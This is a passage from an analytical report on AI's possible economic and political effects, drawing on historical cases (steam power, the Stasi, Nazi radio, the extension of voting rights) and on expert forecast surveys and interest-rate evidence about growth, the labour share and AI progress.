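Two jumps are far too few to support a forecast of the third. The researcher with the formula points out that, on Hanson's logic, the jump after next could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. That would be absurd, so something must stop the pattern before then, but history doesn't show whether it stops before or after the next jump.

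The second jump was gradual. Crafts puts British growth at 1.2% a year between 1770 and 1800, 1.6% between 1800 and 1830, and 2.3% between 1830 and 1860. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. New technology may spread faster now. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), computers and communications raised productivity much faster, and by much more, than early steam did.

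Still, the history is good evidence that 150 years of 2% growth in America doesn't rule out much faster growth. In 1700, there had been almost no growth for thousands of years, yet growth later sped up. The loop from ideas to output to more people broke down when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI systems that did research could restore it. If they did, the rise in growth might start out small. Another participant in the discussion imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10.

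### The Stasi's informers

In 1989 East Germany had 16.4 million people. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and about 189,000 informers, or one for every 87. At the same rates, the hypothetical country of 10 million would need about 55,000 staff and 115,000 informers. If software read everybody's messages instead, the country would need only about 1,250 analysts to check the false alarms.

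In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied how Stasi spying affected people after East Germany ceased to exist. As with police software in China, simply comparing places with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

They therefore compared areas on either side of internal administrative borders. Two neighbouring counties usually have similar people and jobs, but they could have very different numbers of informers if they belonged to different parts of the Stasi's organisation. Lichter and colleagues then used the administrative features of the system to isolate differences in spying that did not come from local conditions. (Economists call this an instrumental variable.)

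More spying led to a lasting drop in trust in other people and in institutions. The 2016 version by Lichter and colleagues also found that, through the 1990s and 2000s, there was less social activity, fewer people were self-employed, unemployment was higher and more people moved away. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, found fewer patents per person. It used a second method for the economic effects, which removes constant differences between counties, such as having a port or poor soil.

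Every county in the comparison had informers, so it measures the effect of more spying within a dictatorship. No statistical method can turn it into good evidence about the effect of a country's first cameras. Informers were also friends, colleagues and sometimes spouses of the people they reported on, so anyone who found out had an obvious reason to trust people less. Software that reads messages doesn't require anyone to betray a friend, so it might damage trust between people less, but that is no reason to expect less damage to trust in the state.

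AI would also free rulers from relying on hundreds of thousands of people for surveillance, as the Stasi always did. The East German state had to pay, supervise and monitor these people. They couldn't save the government in the autumn of 1989, when crowds too large to arrest filled the streets of Leipzig and the leadership decided not to shoot. Software might have found the first organisers sooner, but it would not have made the decision about whether to shoot any easier.

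### Radio and the Nazi vote

German radio is an unusually good test of mass persuasion because control of it changed hands while elections were still taking place. Until 1929 the stations broadcast concerts, lectures and weather, with almost no politics. The democratic Weimar government then introduced political news that favoured its own side, and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. On 30 January 1933 Adolf Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

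*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used the location and power of transmitters to calculate radio reception in each of 958 districts. It then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and poor reception.

| Election | Who controlled political radio | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
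| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio lowered the Nazis' vote share by about 4 percentage points when their opponents controlled it, and raised it by about 3 points when the Nazis did. That increase was about a quarter of the Nazis' total gain between the November 1932 and March 1933 elections.

Transmitters stood near big cities, so good reception might partly reflect other features of city life. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, social conditions and earlier votes. They also checked the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical, and found no link between reception and the Nazi vote. The reversal in radio's effect is even better evidence, because a fixed difference between districts couldn't slow the Nazi vote's growth in 1930 and speed it up in 1933. But in 1933 the police were also arresting Communist leaders and Nazis were attacking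 opponents' meetings. If this happened more in places with good reception, it could account for part of the effect.

Weimar radio seems to have been more persuasive than Nazi radio. If four voters listened to each registered set, Weimar radio convinced about 37% of its audience not to vote for extremist parties, while Nazi radio convinced about 10% to vote Nazi. But it is easier to put people off a party than to win them over. The Nazis also had only five weeks, and their campaign was aimed mostly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

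After the Nazis had consolidated power, the effect of their broadcasts depended on an area's history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by medieval pogroms. Radio increased antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had deep roots, but reduced both in places with a Jewish community and little history of antisemitism.

Who controls the channel matters a great deal for persuasive AI, as it did for radio. The Nazis took over the same technology their opponents had, so they didn't need a better one. A government that could control what the country's most popular chatbot says would be in a similar position. Its propaganda may be less likely to backfire than Nazi radio, which had to send everyone the same message, because a chatbot can adapt to each user's beliefs and drop an argument that isn't working. However, personalisation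 added little in the British trials, and people today can usually hear from many more sources than a German listener could in 1933.

### Soldiers, workers and the vote

The theories about citizens' bargaining power rest on the claim that governments gave ordinary people the vote when they began to need them as soldiers and workers.

Several cases fit the claim about soldiers. About four in ten British men could not vote before the First World War, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, reformers campaigned for "one man, one vote, one rifle", and most men gained the vote in 1909. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age to 18, the age at which it could draft men.

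Strikes also won people the vote. In 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike, and within days parliament gave all adult men a vote, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Finland, then part of the Russian Empire, had a general strike in 1905, and the following year it gave the vote to both men and women.

But about as many cases count against the military argument. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 but still gave the rich far more voting power than the poor until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but Southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, all before it introduced conscription in 1916. Mass armies may have sped up reform in some countries, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for extending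 the vote.

The evidence fits the argument about labour better, though British workers waited a long time for the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832. In 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform, many of them angry about the collapse of weavers' pay, and troops broke up the meeting by force in the Peterloo Massacre. The reform of 1832 mainly helped the middle classes, including factory owners. Many urban workers got the vote only in 1867, after industry had depended on them for decades. Workers could apply pressure because industry needed them, but they also had to organise.

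The weavers at Peterloo are a worrying precedent for AI. There were many of them and they had a serious grievance, but machines were taking over their work, so they had little power to threaten a strike. Workers with more leverage succeeded later. If AI replaced most workers at once, there might be no group left with that leverage.

More reassuringly, people have kept the vote after governments stopped needing them in one of these roles. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France phased out conscription around 2000, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer called up. Courts, parties and habit can evidently protect a right after its original cause has gone. But both governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, and still recruited soldiers from among their citizens. AI could remove all these needs within a short time.

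## Forecasts and surveys of experts

History can't show how likely AI is to end governments' need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers, or how soon it might happen. A forecaster can combine models, experiments, statistics and history into one probability, which others can later check against events. The forecast adds no new facts about the future, so its value depends on the forecaster's judgement, which is best assessed by how their earlier forecasts turned out.

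### How to score a forecast

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose someone believes a recession is 70% likely. If they say 70%, they score 0.09 if the recession comes and 0.49 if it doesn't, so they expect 0.21 on average. If they say 100% to sound confident, they expect 0.30. Forecasters therefore expect the best score when they state the probability they believe.

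Forecasters usually predict a quantity such as growth by giving a median and a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. Over many questions, about eight results in ten should fall inside the ranges. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a miss may only be bad luck.

Groups of forecasters often do well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the analysis found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. The questions looked ahead by hours to years, and forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet.

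### What economists expect

The most detailed survey on AI and the economy, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

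Participants first said what they expected, then what they would expect if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, and participants had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it.

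| Median forecast for about 2050 | Starting point | Economists' own expectations | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

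The economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, yet expected growth to stay close to its recent rate. They cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Even if progress is rapid, they forecast growth of 3.5%, a rate that Karger and colleagues say the United States last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001. No group's median forecast was close to 13% or 30%.

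The economists expected a larger change in the labour share, with workers receiving 45% of output if progress is rapid, compared with 50% on the economists' own expectations. But Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. Combining the two medians implies that workers' total income would be about 13% higher than without rapid progress, and owners' income 38% higher. The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists but a lower median household income, so they must have expected even more of the gains to go to the rich.

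The labour share may already be falling faster than the economists expected. Their median implied a fall of 1.2 percentage points by 2030. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data, it fell by 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026 alone, though perhaps mostly for reasons other than AI. (The survey started from a higher figure than the bureau now publishes, so only the changes are comparable.)

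There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist's 80% range for growth around 2050 runs from 1% to 7%. The economists' pooled answers give a roughly one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would then be in the workforce, which is far below anything the United States has experienced.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The 69 economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a group of especially well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and location, which hardly changed the results, but they couldn't adjust for how much respondents already cared about AI. They also suspect that the charts of past data shown beside the questions drew some answers towards the historical trend.

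### Why forecasters disagree

Cunningham thinks the main disagreement is about how capable AI will become. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the same view, and says AI researchers expect AGI while most economists do not. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what growth would be in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

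That last figure is tiny partly because the economists thought rapid progress would make little difference to growth by 2030, raising their median forecast only from 2.5% to 3.3%. If one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and another gives it 5%, their growth forecasts should therefore differ by only about 0.12 percentage points. If rapid progress meant growth of 13%, the same disagreement would make their forecasts differ by about 1.6 points. The result therefore shows how these economists differ from one another, but it doesn't rule out Cunningham's explanation for the gap between them and people who expect explosive growth.

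The scenarios also left room for interpretation, and Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. In another exercise, described in *Conference report Threshold 2030*, most attendees expected labour's share to fall, but their expectations about work depended heavily on the AI they were told to assume. The mildest scenario changed wages only slightly, while the most extreme could push people out of cognitive work almost completely. The economists' own expectations are closest to the "modest" case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

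Economists and the public disagreed much more about policy than about growth. Among the public, 57% supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14% of economists. Economists favoured retraining most, with 72% supporting it. Retraining makes sense if displaced workers have other jobs to go to, as most of these economists evidently expect, but it would do little in an economy where machines take over new tasks as fast as people learn them.

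### Surveys from later in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on that survey, also questions a standing panel of experts every month. Between April and May, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have affected society at least as much as agriculture did. Nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters had expected a smaller effect. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it does arrive, expected it around 2050. (AGI here means AI that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person.)

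An effect as large as agriculture's is hard to reconcile with 2.5% growth. The panel and the economists are mostly different people, and a technology can change society greatly without much effect on measured output. People may also be more willing to choose a high level on a vague scale than to forecast a growth rate the country has never had.

Economists' answers to surveys are more cautious, and often too vague to score. In 2025 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over ten years. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. According to 冷眸's *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026), 54% of them expected many or nearly all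 of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. An economist who expected 0.3 percentage points of extra growth could have given the same answer as one who expected 3.

In the short run, economists worry about an AI bust. In a survey dated 30 November, macroeconomists expected growth to continue and most often put the next recession in 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause of that recession would be a collapse in AI spending (Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026)). The 151 business economists in NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) were optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly concerned about how companies are paying for data centres.

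Modest median forecasts don't justify complacency. In July, hundreds of economists signed a call for immediate action on AI's economic effects (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). We can't infer from this what they think is most likely, because an economist who expects 2.5% growth could reasonably sign over a one-in-seven chance of something much worse.

### The record so far

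Most people who made forecasts about AI underestimated it. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed that before the end of July.

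Other checks also mostly show that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

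But the errors aren't always large. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of very hard mathematics (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), fairly close on computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% achieved), and 20 points too low on hacking. People who chose to take the survey may have followed AI more closely than the public in Todd's comparison.

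These forecasts mainly cover what AI can do and what AI companies earn, and much less growth and wages, where the changes so far have been small. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of American GDP, so AI revenue could beat every forecast without noticeably changing the growth rate. AI has improved very fast since early 2025 but growth has so far not jumped, so someone who predicted AI progress correctly could still have been wrong to expect a jump in growth from it.

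The economists' accuracy over the past two years is little evidence that they will be right about the 2030s, because they and the people who expect explosive growth mostly agree that little should happen at first. The rapid scenario probably deserves a higher probability than the 14% economists gave it, because it is a forecast about AI's abilities, which forecasters have tended to underestimate.

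### What interest rates imply

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates should rise if people expect either fast growth or a serious risk of extinction. People who expect to be far richer in ten years, or to die before then, have less reason to save now. When people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise.

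A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + γg + d

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everybody expected growth of 13%, it would be 14%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%.

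Using data from many countries, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term rates do rise when people expect faster growth. When they first made the argument in 2023, rates were far too low for investors to expect either outcome soon.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined changes in American bond yields, rather than their level, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the same theory, this means investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

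That is a surprising response to better AI, but it has several possible explanations. Investors react to how a model compares with their expectations, so an impressive release can still disappoint them. There were also few major releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks.

A more basic objection is that AI could make some people save more. A worker who expects growth of 13% but also expects to lose their job has good reason to save, and enough such workers could hold interest rates down. The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth, which a falling labour share would prevent.

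Interest rates are also a poor guide to unlikely outcomes. With the values above, if investors saw a one-in-ten chance of ten years of 13% growth and otherwise expected 2%, the ten-year rate would rise by only about 0.7 points. Government deficits, inflation or heavy borrowing to build data centres could easily raise rates that much. So low rates are fairly good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but not that they think it impossible. Investors could also be wrong, since many people have underestimated AI.

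EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether, by the end of 2033, American output per person will rise within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll would pay $80,000 if it does and receive $20,000 if it doesn't. Dwarkesh Patel and the philosopher Will MacAskill are on the other side. Robin Hanson sides with Moll, although his estimates of past jumps in growth suggest another could come. Patel and MacAskill come out ahead on average if the chance is above 20%, but they may need to be more confident than that, because $80,000 would matter less to them in a country getting rich so quickly.

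### Surveillance, persuasion and political power

There are far fewer forecasts about the cost of surveillance, persuasion and lie detection. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed AI experts and registered American voters about 18 risks, from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more serious than experts did, and wanted slower AI development. Both groups preferred international oversight to oversight by national governments or companies. Because these ratings measure how worried people are, later events can't show which group was right.

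Newer surveys address the subject only indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring 2026 panel, 58% of experts but only 37% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, while 39% of the public thought it would make people worse at them. These answers have some bearing on how easily AI might manipulate voters, but the question didn't mention persuasion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, from July, asked foreign policy experts about the global order in 2035, not about governments' power over their own citizens.

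The closest thing to a scored record of forecasts may be *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It lists probabilities from experts, an online forecasting community and AI systems side by side, and tracks which questions have been settled, but the experts answered only six of the questions. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the future of the labour share had drawn only 37 forecasters, even though the labour share has an official data series (Metaculus' *What will the labor share of national income (%) be*).

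One reason for the shortage is that a forecasting question can only be scored if everyone will accept the answer, and governments don't publish what it costs them to watch a dissident. Organisers can avoid this problem by having a panel of experts decide what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for AGI. Participants then have to predict what the panel will think, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will happen. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it had to correct an early report after critics pointed out that it had confused the two.

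For persuasion and lie detection, researchers could avoid the problem by repeating the same experiment every year. They could ask forecasters to predict how much a vote will cost in a trial like Chen and colleagues', or how accurately the best program will classify a fixed set of recordings that were not used to develop it. For surveillance, they could use the prices in public contracts, although those records are incomplete.
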